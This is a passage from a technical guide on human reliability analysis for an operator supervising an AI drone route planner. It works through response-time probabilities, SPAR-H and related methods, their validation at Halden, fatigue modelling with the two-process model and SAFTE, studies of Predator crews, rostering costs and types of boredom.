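The rested operator is too slow on slightly more than one demand in 100. That alone exceeds the corridor's allowance of 0.01, which also has to cover tired operators and failed links.

If only 45 seconds are available, the same steps give ln(45/30) = 0.405, then 0.405/0.3 = 1.35, and a failure probability of 0.088. Losing a quarter of the time makes failure more than eight times as likely. A map that refreshes only every 15 seconds could cause that loss in the worst case.

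Since all these inputs are invented, it is worth checking how far the answer moves when they change.

| Change to the example | Probability of being too slow |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.010 |
| 45 seconds available instead of 60 | 0.088 |
| Median of 33 seconds instead of 30 | 0.023 |
| Spread of 0.4 instead of 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Spread of 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation | 0.0015 |

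Increasing the median by only three seconds more than doubles the failures. The spread has an even larger effect, and it is harder to measure because it depends on slow responses, which are rare. In the last row, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a result seven times lower than the lognormal. A precise figure is hard to justify because both curves might fit a small set of measured times about equally well.

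The spread also affects design choices. Suppose a new interface cut the median to 27 seconds but occasionally confused operators, raising the spread to 0.4. Most responses would be quicker, and operators would probably prefer the new interface, but the probability of failure would rise to 0.023.

An analyst can also calculate the median response time needed to meet a given limit. With a spread of 0.3, the operator meets a limit of 0.01 if the time available is at least 2.01 times the median. If 45 seconds are available, designers have to bring the median down to about 22 seconds, for instance with an alarm that helps the operator notice sooner. The curve assumes that the operator always responds eventually, so the model needs a separate term for signals the operator misses altogether.

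### Human reliability analysis with SPAR-H

When there are no measured response times, an analyst can use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at a given task under given conditions. Many of these methods come from nuclear power. One of them, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), is used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts with a base error rate and multiplies it by factors that reflect the conditions. SPAR-H does not help identify possible failures, so the analyst has to supply a complete scenario.

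The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, from interpreting a complicated situation to deciding to act, and has a base error rate of 0.01. Action has a base error rate of 0.001, which reflects slips such as pressing the wrong button. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to include both by default and justify leaving either out, because people rarely act without some thought.

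The analyst then rates eight conditions, called performance shaping factors. The multipliers below are for diagnosis and come from the method's 2005 worksheets. A nominal rating always has a multiplier of 1.

| Factor | Better than nominal | Worse than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 | Barely adequate 10; inadequate means certain failure |
| Stress | – | High 2; extreme 5 |
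| Complexity | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 | Moderate 2; high 5 |
| Experience and training | High 0.5 | Low 10 |
| Procedures | Diagnostic 0.5 | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 |
| Displays and controls | Good 0.5 | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 |
| Fitness for duty | – | Degraded 5; unfit means certain failure |
| Work processes | Good 0.8 | Poor 2 |

For the rested surveillance operator, an analyst might rate every factor as nominal. The estimate is then the sum of the two parts:

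0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011.

The SPAR-H estimate of 0.011 is very close to the 0.010 from the response times, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm either figure, because SPAR-H gives 0.011 for any task rated nominal on every factor, whether it takes seconds or an hour.

SPAR-H is also too coarse for tasks that last only seconds. An analyst can claim extra time for a diagnosis only if more than 30 minutes are available, so 60 seconds and 45 seconds would both count as nominal. SPAR-H gives 0.011 in either case, while the response-time calculation gives 0.010 for 60 seconds and 0.088 for 45 seconds. SPAR-H was designed for control rooms, where operators may have many minutes to work out what is wrong.

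SPAR-H is more useful for examining conditions other than time. Suppose the designers add an alarm that names the aircraft and the corridor. An analyst could rate the diagnosis as obvious if there is only one event, the indications are unambiguous and the operator has met the situation before, at least in training. The estimate would then fall to 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.002. If instead the enlarged camera picture covers part of the map, an analyst might rate the display as poor, which would raise the estimate to 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 = 0.101. This is about nine times the estimate for a nominal display, and two careful analysts could easily disagree about which of the two ratings fits a partly covered map.

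With several bad conditions, the multiplication can produce a probability above 1. If the map misleadingly shows the planned route instead of the true track (50) and the operator is inexperienced (10), the diagnosis part comes to 0.01 × 500 = 5. SPAR-H has a correction for this, in which N is the base rate and C is the product of the multipliers:

corrected probability = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1).

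Here it gives 5/5.99, or about 0.83. Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one cause twice. For example, a shortage of time causes stress, but the analyst should raise the stress rating only if something else is also causing stress. Fatigue is rated as degraded fitness, which has a multiplier of 5 whether the operator has worked a long day or gone a night without sleep.

### When a second person makes the same mistake

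Designers often respond to a worrying estimate by adding a second person. Suppose a supervisor in the same room also watches the map and, considered alone, would miss the stray aircraft on one demand in 20. If the two failures were independent, the probability of both people failing would be 0.011 × 0.05 = 0.00055, far below the limit. But the operator's failure may make the supervisor's more likely. To account for this, SPAR-H uses five levels of dependence from an older method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). N is now the supervisor's own failure probability, 0.05.

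| Dependence | Probability that the supervisor fails once the operator has failed | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | N = 0.05 | 0.00055 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 = 0.10 | 0.0011 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 = 0.19 | 0.0020 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 = 0.53 | 0.0058 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.011 |

With high dependence, the supervisor only halves the risk. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts not to routinely assume dependence between separate human failures. They look for a psychological reason, usually a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one failure to the next. Misleading feedback is one of their examples. Two people would share a wrong picture if they read the same faulty map, but probably not if they had different sources of information. A supervisor who watches the corridor on radar therefore reduces the risk more than one who looks over the operator's shoulder.

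The NRC has since published IDHEAS-G (2021), a general methodology in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the next action. This takes more work than picking a level from a table, but it suits the surveillance system better because the analysis depends on what the supervisor would see.

Whaley and colleagues also suggest a floor of 0.00001 for the probability of a single human error in SPAR-H, because below that level the analyst would have to include very unlikely events, such as the operator having a fatal heart attack. They expect most estimates for operators responding to an accident to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. A reviewer can therefore reject a safety argument that depends on an operator failing only once in a million demands, without checking the multipliers.

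### HEART and CREAM

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, also multiplies a base error rate. The analyst takes the base rate for one of several generic kinds of task and scales the multiplier for each condition by how strongly that condition applies. A shortage of time can multiply the error rate by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40 per cent of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The scaling makes HEART more flexible than SPAR-H, but the analyst must also guess how strongly each condition applies.

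CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, starts from the context in which the operator works. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions and uses them to judge how much control the operator has over events. The four modes of control, from least to most, are scrambled (actions are close to random), opportunistic, tactical and strategic. Each corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The range for tactical control is 0.001 to 0.1, so the analyst could not use the basic version to determine whether the surveillance operator meets a limit of 0.01. It is better for initially identifying scenarios that need closer study.

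### Simulating the tasks one by one

SPAR-H treats the operator's response as one event with a single probability. Task-network simulation instead models the response as a sequence of separate tasks and runs that sequence many times, with durations and errors that vary from run to run. The US Army's tool for this is IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool).

The analyst enters a mission as a network of tasks and specifies who performs each one, how long it takes and how much that varies. The analyst also enters the chance of an error and its consequence, such as repeating the task or failing the mission. Finally, the analyst rates how heavily each task loads the operator's eyes, ears, mind and hands.

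One run of the corridor scenario might go as follows, with invented times. The planner turns the aircraft at time zero. The program draws 15 seconds for noticing, 9 for understanding, 3 for deciding and 5 for acting. It then draws an error in which the operator selects the wrong aircraft, so the acting task repeats and takes another 5 seconds. With 2 seconds of link delay, the total is 39 seconds, and the run succeeds with 21 seconds to spare.

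The next run draws different values. If the inputs reproduce the median and spread used earlier, about 104 runs in 10,000 will take longer than 60 seconds. In 1,000 runs the analyst would expect about 10 failures, and chance could easily change that number by about three in either direction. Extra runs reduce this noise, but they do not correct a wrong estimate of how long the operator takes to notice the track.

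Besides the share of failed runs, the analyst gets the distribution of completion times, the tasks that caused the failures and the operator's workload from moment to moment. These might show that most late responses begin while the operator is studying the camera picture, which the analyst could not learn from a single probability.

IMPRINT treats conditions such as heat, cold, noise, protective clothing and lack of sleep as stressors, and adjusts the time or accuracy of each task according to the abilities it requires. Thick gloves, for example, slow an operator entering a heading but hardly affect the decision to enter one. SPAR-H would instead apply one multiplier to the whole action.

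Simulation also handles interruptions well. Suppose that on 30 per cent of demands the operator is busy with a camera fault and needs another 20 seconds to finish. Only 40 seconds then remain, and the probability of being too slow rises to 0.169. Across all demands the result is

0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.169 ≈ 0.058.

The operator is rested and just as quick as before, but fails almost six times as often. This case is simple enough to work out by hand, but simulation is much easier when there are four aircraft, several kinds of interruption and an operator who sometimes drops one task for another.

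### Other models of the operator

IMPRINT is a discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, compares discrete-event models with system dynamics, which tracks how quantities rise and fall through feedback. The review starts from the problem that combat simulations represent the physical side of uncrewed systems in detail but the operator poorly, so a simulated mission may succeed because its operator never gets tired or distracted.

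They identified five human attributes that affect how well a supervised system performs: trust, the value of the operator's interventions, workload, attention and situational awareness, and learning. One measure of workload is utilisation, the percentage of the mission during which the operator is busy making decisions. It excludes monitoring, so an operator who spends the mission watching the map has a utilisation close to zero. Wang and Kosowski report that performance peaks at a moderate workload and declines on either side, so low utilisation does not necessarily mean that the operator has spare capacity.

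System dynamics is suited to effects that build up. In the surveillance system, an operator with a heavier workload checks fewer routes. More routing errors then go uncorrected, which adds to the workload. Analysts mark each link in such a loop with a plus sign, or with a minus sign if more of one thing leads to less of the next. This loop has two minus signs, and an even number means that the loop reinforces itself, so an operator who falls behind tends to fall further behind.

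A system-dynamics model can represent how trust and workload drift over an eight-hour shift, but it is little help in estimating whether one response takes 50 seconds or 65. A task network is designed for that. An analyst could use the system-dynamics model to estimate the operator's likely state at each hour, then use the task network to simulate the response from that state.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case the model allows. Wang and Pinto contrast this with simulation, which tests only the scenarios that somebody runs. For the surveillance system, a verification team could try to prove that the operator can always reach the turn command within two inputs, whatever the display is doing. If an obscure menu prevents this, the team should find it, whereas a thousand simulated runs might never open that menu.

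The proof is only as reliable as its model of the person, and Wang and Pinto consider the human much harder to model than the machine. Boredom, trust and workload are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Formal verification is therefore most convincing for questions about the interface, such as which commands are available in each mode. The designer still needs measured times, or a simulation based on them, to find out how often a person is too slow.

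### How well the estimates match real crews

The main test of human reliability methods against real operators took place in a nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared 14 analyses by 13 teams with the performance of 14 licensed crews, though not all crews took part in every task. The scenarios were a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater to the steam generators, each in a simple and a complex version. They contained 15 possible human failures. The teams made their predictions without knowing how the crews had done, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

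After the NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the methods' remaining estimates still differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and by about a factor of ten in the loss-of-water scenarios. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so an analyst cannot choose a supposedly pessimistic method and trust that the true value is lower than its estimate.

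Many methods underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest tasks. Every crew that attempted one particular tube-rupture task failed it, yet one team had predicted a failure probability of 0.025. That team assumed that crews who had started the correct procedure had also made the correct diagnosis, so it counted only slips in carrying out the steps. Other teams correctly described the difficulties the crews would face but did not raise their predicted failure probabilities to match.

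One of the loss-of-water tasks is particularly relevant to the corridor example. The crews had to start an emergency form of cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. They had enough time if they noticed the signal to start it, but two of the three level readings had failed and masked that signal. Seven of ten crews did not act in time. Some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the readings. An analyst who compared the time needed with the time available, and assumed that the crews would see the signal promptly, would have concluded that they were likely to act in time.

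All seven crews that had failed then started the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams, using dependence rules based on THERP, had expected the first failure to make a second much more likely, but the crews had received new information in the meantime. In the surveillance example, this supports checking what the supervisor can see before choosing a level of dependence.

The international study did not test whether different analysts get the same answer with the same method, because that would have needed several teams per method. The NRC supported a second study in a US plant simulator, partly to deal with such limitations, and its conclusions largely agreed with those of the first. According to Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, the second study was also meant to confirm and extend the earlier findings. *Model, Method,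 and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes discrepancies between analysts to a lack of clear guidance. The partly covered map shows how this can happen even with a method as simple as SPAR-H.

Practitioners commonly reply that the absolute numbers matter less than the order, because designers can still use a method that identifies the riskiest task or shows whether a change makes a task safer. The evidence from Halden partly supports this. Taken together, the fourteen analyses mostly predicted the observed order of difficulty in the tube-rupture scenarios, and they correctly rated the complex loss-of-water scenario as harder than the simple one. But many individual analyses got the order wrong, and the order varied between methods, so a designer with only one analysis cannot count on it to be as accurate as the group.

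These estimates are probably safest for comparing the same task with and without one large change. If SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.011 without an alarm and 0.002 with one, the alarm is very likely to help, even if both figures are wrong. The method is much less reliable for choosing between two displays with estimates of 0.011 and 0.015. Written accounts of how the operator might fail are often more useful than the numbers. In the Halden study, the teams that concentrated on such accounts often anticipated what the crews would do, though their probabilities were not necessarily better.

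The NRC limits its results mainly to control-room actions but expects them to be relevant to other uses of these methods. There is little reason to expect better accuracy for a lone operator who supervises an AI planner and has one minute to act, since those conditions differ greatly from those of a trained crew with written emergency procedures. Three groups fed the Halden scenarios or data into simulations, one of them built with Micro Saint, the software on which IMPRINT runs. The NRC did not compare the simulation results with the crews' performance, so the study does not show whether simulation would be more accurate.

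For the corridor, an error of a factor of ten in either direction would put the rested operator's failure probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The limit of 0.01 is in the middle of that range, so tables of multipliers cannot show that the operator meets it. The designers would have to measure response times on a realistic simulator, and a few sessions would not be enough. The NRC calculated that even after 14 attempts with no failures, the true failure probability could plausibly be as high as 0.13.

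## Modelling fatigue, shifts and rest

The failure probability of 0.010 for the helicopter corridor applies to a rested operator. A fatigue model uses hours of sleep and time of day to estimate how much a given roster fatigues the operator. It produces a score, which the analyst must convert into seconds.

### How a fatigue model works

Fatigue models start from two influences on alertness. Sleep pressure builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock adds a daily rhythm, which in young adults reaches its low point at about six in the morning. Some models add a third influence, *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking, which matters for an operator who goes straight from a bunk to the console.

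The sleep researcher Alexander Borbély combined the first two influences in 1982 in what is now called the two-process model. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, describe its mathematics. Sleep pressure, H, runs from 0 to 1. If H₀ is its value when the person wakes up or falls asleep, and t is the number of hours since then,

awake: H = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

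asleep: H = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

Sleep removes pressure more than four times as fast as waking builds it up, which is why eight hours in bed can make up for sixteen hours awake. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces the two constants to an experiment with eight healthy people. It also gives a formula for sleepiness, B, in which C stands for the body clock:

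B = H − 0.133 × C

In that work, C comes from a detailed model of how the body clock responds to light. For a calculation by hand, a cosine wave that rises from −1 at 06:00 to +1 at 18:00 is close enough.

Researchers can measure sleep pressure through the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Skeldon and Dijk acknowledge that nobody has found a similar physical measure for the strength of the body clock's influence, or for the thresholds at which people fall asleep and wake up. Modellers chose those values to reproduce the sleep patterns they observed.

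### One night shift, hour by hour

Suppose the surveillance aircraft fly round the clock, with shifts starting at midnight, 08:00 and 16:00. An operator who normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.093. On the day of the first night shift the operator gets up at 07:00 as usual and does not nap. By 06:00 the next morning, the start of the seventh hour on duty, the operator has been awake for 23 hours:

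H = 1 − 0.907 × e^(−23/18.2) = 0.744

B = 0.744 − 0.133 × (−1) = 0.877

| Moment | Hours awake | Sleep pressure H | Body clock C | Sleepiness B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift, 14:00 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| First night shift, 00:00 | 17 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| First night shift, 03:00 | 20 | 0.70 | −0.71 | 0.79 |
| First night shift, 06:00 | 23 | 0.74 | −1 | 0.88 |
| First night shift, 08:00 | 25 | 0.77 | −0.87 | 0.89 |
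| Second night shift, 06:00, after sleeping from 09:00 to 15:00 | 15 | 0.64 | −1 | 0.78 |

An operator has worked for six hours by 14:00 on the day shift and by 06:00 on the night shift, but the fatigue score is 0.32 on the day shift and 0.88 on the night shift. A rule that only limits shift length misses this difference, about two thirds of which comes from the hours awake and one third from the body clock.

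At about half past midnight, using Skeldon and Dijk's threshold values, sleep pressure passes the point at which a person would normally fall asleep. From then on, staying awake takes effort. Light, coffee or motivation may help for a while, but the operator has more than seven hours left to work. The chance of falling asleep needs a separate estimate from the slowing of responses, because a sleeping operator does not respond at all.

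### From a score to seconds

A sleepiness of 0.88 has no unit, and a designer cannot work out from it alone how long the operator will take to turn an aircraft. The US military has used a model with a more convenient output, SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness). *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* describes SAFTE as an extension of the two-process model and says it was originally developed for the US Army and Air Force. SAFTE includes sleep inertia, and its output is effectiveness, a percentage of the person's rested level.

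The simplest conversion treats effectiveness as working speed. In the invented example, the rested operator spends 28 seconds noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and the link adds 2 seconds. At an effectiveness of 83 per cent, the operator's part takes 28/0.83 = 34 seconds. Fatigue does not slow the link, so the median response becomes 36 seconds, a fifth longer than before. The lognormal calculation then gives

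P(T > 60) = 1 − Φ(ln(60/36)/0.3) = 1 − Φ(1.70) ≈ 0.044.

The tired operator is too slow about four times as often as the rested one.

This conversion is the weakest step in the analysis. Researchers have tested SAFTE mainly against the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches for a signal, often for ten minutes, and presses a button each time it appears. They record the reaction times and count any response that takes more than half a second as a lapse. The surveillance operator's task is quite different, because the operator spends most of the 28 seconds noticing and understanding an unexpected track. A person who presses a button 20 per cent more slowly may not take 20 per cent longer to realise that a route is wrong. Fatigue might make a few responses very late and leave most unchanged, which would increase the spread but not the median.

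| What the analyst assumes about fatigue | Failure on demand |
|---|---|
| All the operator's work slows; median 36 seconds, spread 0.3 | 0.044 |
| Only noticing and understanding slow, each by a fifth; median 34 seconds, spread 0.3 | 0.029 |
| The median stays at 30 seconds, but the spread rises to 0.4 | 0.042 |
| The median rises to 36 seconds and the spread to 0.4 | 0.101 |
| SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness applies to diagnosis and action | 0.055 |

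A slower median and a wider spread give almost the same result when 60 seconds are available, but with only 45 seconds the slower median gives 0.23 and the wider spread 0.16. The analyst would have to time tired people doing this task to find out which assumption is right.

Some evidence suggests that SAFTE's predictions can distinguish bad shifts from good ones. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* cites a study of 1,400 rail accidents in which predicted alertness was associated with the risk of accidents attributed to human factors. It also cites an aviation study in which the predictions correlated with measured reaction times and lapses. But a significant correlation can still be too weak to give a useful number. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* compares SAFTE's scores with Brazilian airline crews' own ratings on a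 nine-point sleepiness scale. Between the lowest and highest ratings, predicted effectiveness fell only from about 97.7 to 94.7 per cent. The researchers warn that the software may therefore miss high levels of fatigue. In the corridor example, a score of 94.7 would raise the failure probability only from 0.010 to 0.016. Self-ratings do not measure performance, so the crews may have coped better than they felt, but a planner should not approve a roster based on the score alone.

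The example uses a failure probability of 0.044 for the last 2.4 hours of each night shift. If demands arrive evenly around the clock, 10 per cent of them fall in this period, which contributes 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0044 to the average probability of failure. That is almost half of the corridor's limit of 0.01 for all conditions together. Dividing the day into two states is crude because it counts the operator at 03:00 as rested, although the sleepiness score at that hour is much closer to the dawn score than to the day-shift score.

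### Studies of Predator crews

Much of the research on fatigue in drone crews comes from one US Air Force squadron, which flew armed Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force flight surgeon, worked on three studies of the squadron between 2004 and 2006. The studies are about twenty years old, and the squadron was short-staffed at the time, so they are better evidence of the effects of understaffing than of how tired drone crews are in general.

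Only one of the three studies tested people at work. In April and May 2005, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues tested 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff before and after their shifts (*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, 2006). Mood, alertness, mental arithmetic and simulated flying all got worse over a shift, whether people worked days, evenings or nights. Questionnaire answers suggested that 54 per cent might have met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, compared with 7 per cent of a group of 44 crew members from AWACS radar aircraft, who also had a heavy workload.

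All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying hours over 30 and 90 days. Those limits evidently did little to prevent this kind of fatigue, perhaps because they are based on hours in control of an aircraft, regardless of the time of day. Thompson and colleagues also ran the crews' sleep logs through SAFTE and counted anyone with an effectiveness below 75 per cent as significantly impaired. The odds of such impairment were about 12 times higher on the night shift than on the day shift, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 139. The sample therefore supports the direction of the effect but is too small to give a useful estimate of its size.

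*A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) raises a problem for any model that relies on sleep times. The survey covered 172 shift workers, 31 of them drone crew. People in the drone squadron were more fatigued than those in an AWACS squadron, whether they flew the aircraft or maintained them. They slept no less, however, and across the whole sample hours of sleep did not correlate with fatigue. The questionnaires measured lasting fatigue, so a sleep-based model could still be right about alertness at a given hour. But such a model would give two squadrons with identical sleep logs the same score, even if workload or a shortage of staff had worn one of them down.

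The squadron then changed its roster. Pilots had been changing shifts every week, with alternating breaks of one and three days. Under the new roster they worked six days, had three off, and changed shifts once a month. Researchers expected less fatigue because body clocks would have longer to adjust. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) found no improvement among the 66 pilots and sensor operators surveyed a year later. Nearly half were so sleepy during the day that it was likely to affect their work. About 40 per cent reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the control station during a boring period.

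The surveys were anonymous and no second squadron kept the old roster, so a heavier workload could have hidden some benefit. To look for a better roster without waiting another year, Tvaryanas and colleagues used SAFTE to simulate four of them over 180 days. The new roster did better than one that changed shifts every two days. Permanent night work did as well as the new roster, but only if people also slept by day on their days off, and 40 per cent of the crew rarely or never kept to their working sleep times on those days. No roster beat the one the squadron already had. The team concluded that the main cause was too few people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, and the requirement was 12.

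They compare their results with a threshold of 77.5 per cent effectiveness, which represents performance on the day after a night without sleep. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, treats scores below 70 as a sign of high risk. Thompson and colleagues chose 75 per cent, which makes three cut-offs for one model. *Forecasting crew fatigue risk on international flights under different policies in China* points out that SAFTE sets no acceptable level and that comparing scores is better than applying a threshold. A contract that requires "at least 77.5 per cent effectiveness" would therefore look more exact than it is. A requirement to show that the chosen roster scores better than the realistic alternatives would suit the model better.

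### Burnout and distress

WNCW's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported an Air Force survey in which 29 per cent of drone pilots described themselves as burned out. Among those on active duty, 17 per cent appeared to be clinically distressed, meaning that stress was affecting their work and families. The Air Force gave reasons including long shifts, a shortage of pilots and the daily switch between a war zone and home.

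A 2026 review in the journal *BMJ Military Health* covers 14 studies of military drone operators in the UK, the US, Australia, Italy and Israel. Of the operators, 25 to 37 per cent had severe emotional exhaustion and 13 to 16 per cent had psychological distress, according to Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*, a Vietnamese news report based on an article in *The Telegraph*. The review lists disrupted sleep, unpredictable shifts and a lack of experienced staff among the main causes.

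None of these percentages can go into the corridor calculation. Burnout develops over months, whereas alertness changes within hours, so a burned-out operator may be wide awake at ten in the morning, and even a contented one will be sleepy at dawn after 23 hours awake. An analyst who lengthened the median response time for burnout and again for fatigue would probably count some of the tiredness twice, because burnout questionnaires measure how drained people feel. Rabat (2025), in *Fatigue and management of warfighter mental endurance*, similarly wants researchers to define mental fatigue more precisely so that they measure the right things.

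Burnout belongs in the analysis as part of the staffing assumptions. If people leave or are off sick, their colleagues work more nights and a larger share of demands falls on tired operators. Better figures may come from a study that Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Pentagon must compare rates of burnout, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions in drone crews with those in conventional aircrew, and examine stressors such as shift work and disrupted sleep. It has until December 2026 to report, according to Military Times. The study is about mental health, so it is unlikely to supply response times.

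### What the models leave out

People differ in how well they cope with lack of sleep, but a standard model gives the same score to everyone with the same sleep log. This makes the estimated failure probability too low even if the average median is correct. Suppose fatigue has no effect on half the operators and slows the other half to a median of 42 seconds. The average of the two medians is still 36 seconds, but the slower half account for nearly all the failures, and the failure probability is (0.010 + 0.117)/2, or about 0.064, instead of 0.044.

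The two-process model also handles long periods of short sleep poorly. If an operator sleeps five hours a night, only about a tenth of any difference in sleep pressure carries over from one day to the next:

e^(−19/18.2) × e^(−5/4.2) ≈ 0.11.

Sleep pressure therefore levels off within about three days, and the model gives the same score in the third month of a deployment as in the first week. Other modellers have tried to correct this. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* tested SAFTE and three other models, some of them designed for chronic sleep loss, against reaction times from a simulated space mission with 45 days of restricted sleep. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of human experiments and finds that some results support the two-process model and others contradict it.

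An analyst may not have a reliable sleep log for operators near the front. The Predator crews in Nevada slept at home, but soldiers in Ukraine dig, carry supplies, stand guard and watch for drones while chronically short of sleep, as a reserve officer describes in Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”*. He adds that, in the fifth year of the full-scale war, there was still no representative study of the mental health of Ukrainian first-person-view drone crews. SAFTE can account for interrupted sleep, but only if someone records the interruptions. Its scores are therefore much less certain for an operator in a trench than for one at an air base.

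The equations above have no term for combat stress, which can keep a tired person alert during an attack and prevent sleep afterwards. They also omit stimulants, which military pilots use. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety*, a 2025 systematic review, looked for evidence on caffeine, naps and the wakefulness drug modafinil in military pilots. A designer who relies on such a drug should also model the hours after it wears off and the sleep it may disrupt. In all these cases the model's score could be too high or too low, so a fixed safety margin would not reliably cover the error.

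### What rest costs in staff

Remote control should make rest easy when a fresh crew is available, because that crew can take over while the aircraft stays in the air. In a 2005 plan quoted by Tvaryanas and colleagues, the Pentagon concluded that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance", but this also depends on having a fresh crew. In the invented system, three shifts a day come to 1,095 shifts a year. If each person works 200 shifts a year, one console needs about 5.5 operators, before allowing for breaks.

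| Remedy | Extra operators per console (invented) | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rotation with the same staff | 0 | May give the body clock longer to adjust | The Predator squadron saw no improvement |
| Two-hour nap before the first night shift | 0 | Sleepiness at 06:00 falls from 0.88 to 0.71 | Uses the operator's free time and needs a quiet place |
| Half-hour nap at 03:00, with another half hour to wake up fully | 0.2 | Sleepiness at 06:00 falls from 0.88 to 0.80 | Someone must cover the console for an hour |
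| One relief operator for every four consoles | 1.4 | Gives each operator 90 minutes away from the screen | Two more handovers per operator per shift |
| Six-hour shifts, still 200 a year | 1.8 | Shortens time on duty | One more handover a day, and somebody still works at dawn |
| Two aircraft per operator instead of four | 5.5 | Fewer interruptions and less to watch | The operator is just as sleepy |

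The nap before the shift gives the most benefit for the staff time it takes, and a roster can make it possible by keeping the previous evening free. The time set aside for a nap during the shift includes half an hour for waking up, because an operator called straight from a nap to a 60-second demand would still be groggy. The staffing estimates for naps and relief are based on several consoles sharing the extra people. A unit with a single console would need a whole second person on every shift with a planned break.

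Some experimental evidence supports shorter periods at the controls. Thompson and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which US Army drone operators detected targets less well and reacted more slowly at night on flights of eight to ten hours. On three-hour flights, their performance did not get worse at night. The study was small and does not show where between three and eight hours the decline begins, so it cannot justify six-hour shifts specifically.

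Halving the number of aircraft costs the most and is a poor remedy for fatigue, because it changes neither the operator's hours awake nor their body clock. A designer might still choose it because it would help when two aircraft head for the corridor at once. On a quiet night, though, the operator would have even less to do, and a low workload can itself reduce performance.

Better rest has a limited benefit in the example. Even if a remedy made the operator as quick at dawn as in the afternoon, the contribution from those demands would fall only from 0.0044 to about 0.001. That reduction is roughly a third of the corridor's allowance, which is a large gain if a nap can achieve it but perhaps not enough to justify another 5.5 operators. If the analyst claims the reduction, the staffing it depends on becomes part of the safety case. A unit that loses its relief operator to illness would then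 have to fly fewer hours at night or return to the higher figure.

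## Modelling boredom and loss of attention

A rested operator can still miss the stray aircraft. On a quiet afternoon in the invented system, the planner may route all four aircraft correctly for hours, leaving the operator nothing to decide. People tend to call the resulting problems boredom, a word that covers four different effects. An analyst should distinguish them because each appears differently in data and belongs in a different part of the model.

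| Effect | What happens | How it shows in data | How a model represents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | The operator finds the task tedious and turns to something else | More time spent looking away from the display | A share of demands that arrive while the operator is occupied elsewhere |
| Vigilance decrement | The operator keeps watching but detects fewer signals as the watch goes on | A detection rate that falls from one quarter-hour to the next | A chance of missing the signal that depends on time on watch |
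| Over-trust | The operator sees the signal but assumes the machine is right | Few checks, and wrong outputs accepted almost as readily as correct ones | A chance that the operator notices and does not act |
| Skill loss | The operator understands the problem but handles it slowly or wrongly | Longer times and more errors after months without practice | Longer deciding and acting, and a higher error rate |

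*Boredom in the Workplace*, a research review, treats boredom as closely related to vigilance and task performance. However, a bored operator may still glance at the map often enough to catch every problem, and an interested one may watch closely but trust the planner too much. Detection of problems can decline within half an hour, whereas over-trust and skill loss can build up over months of smooth operation, so an afternoon's test is unlikely to reveal them.

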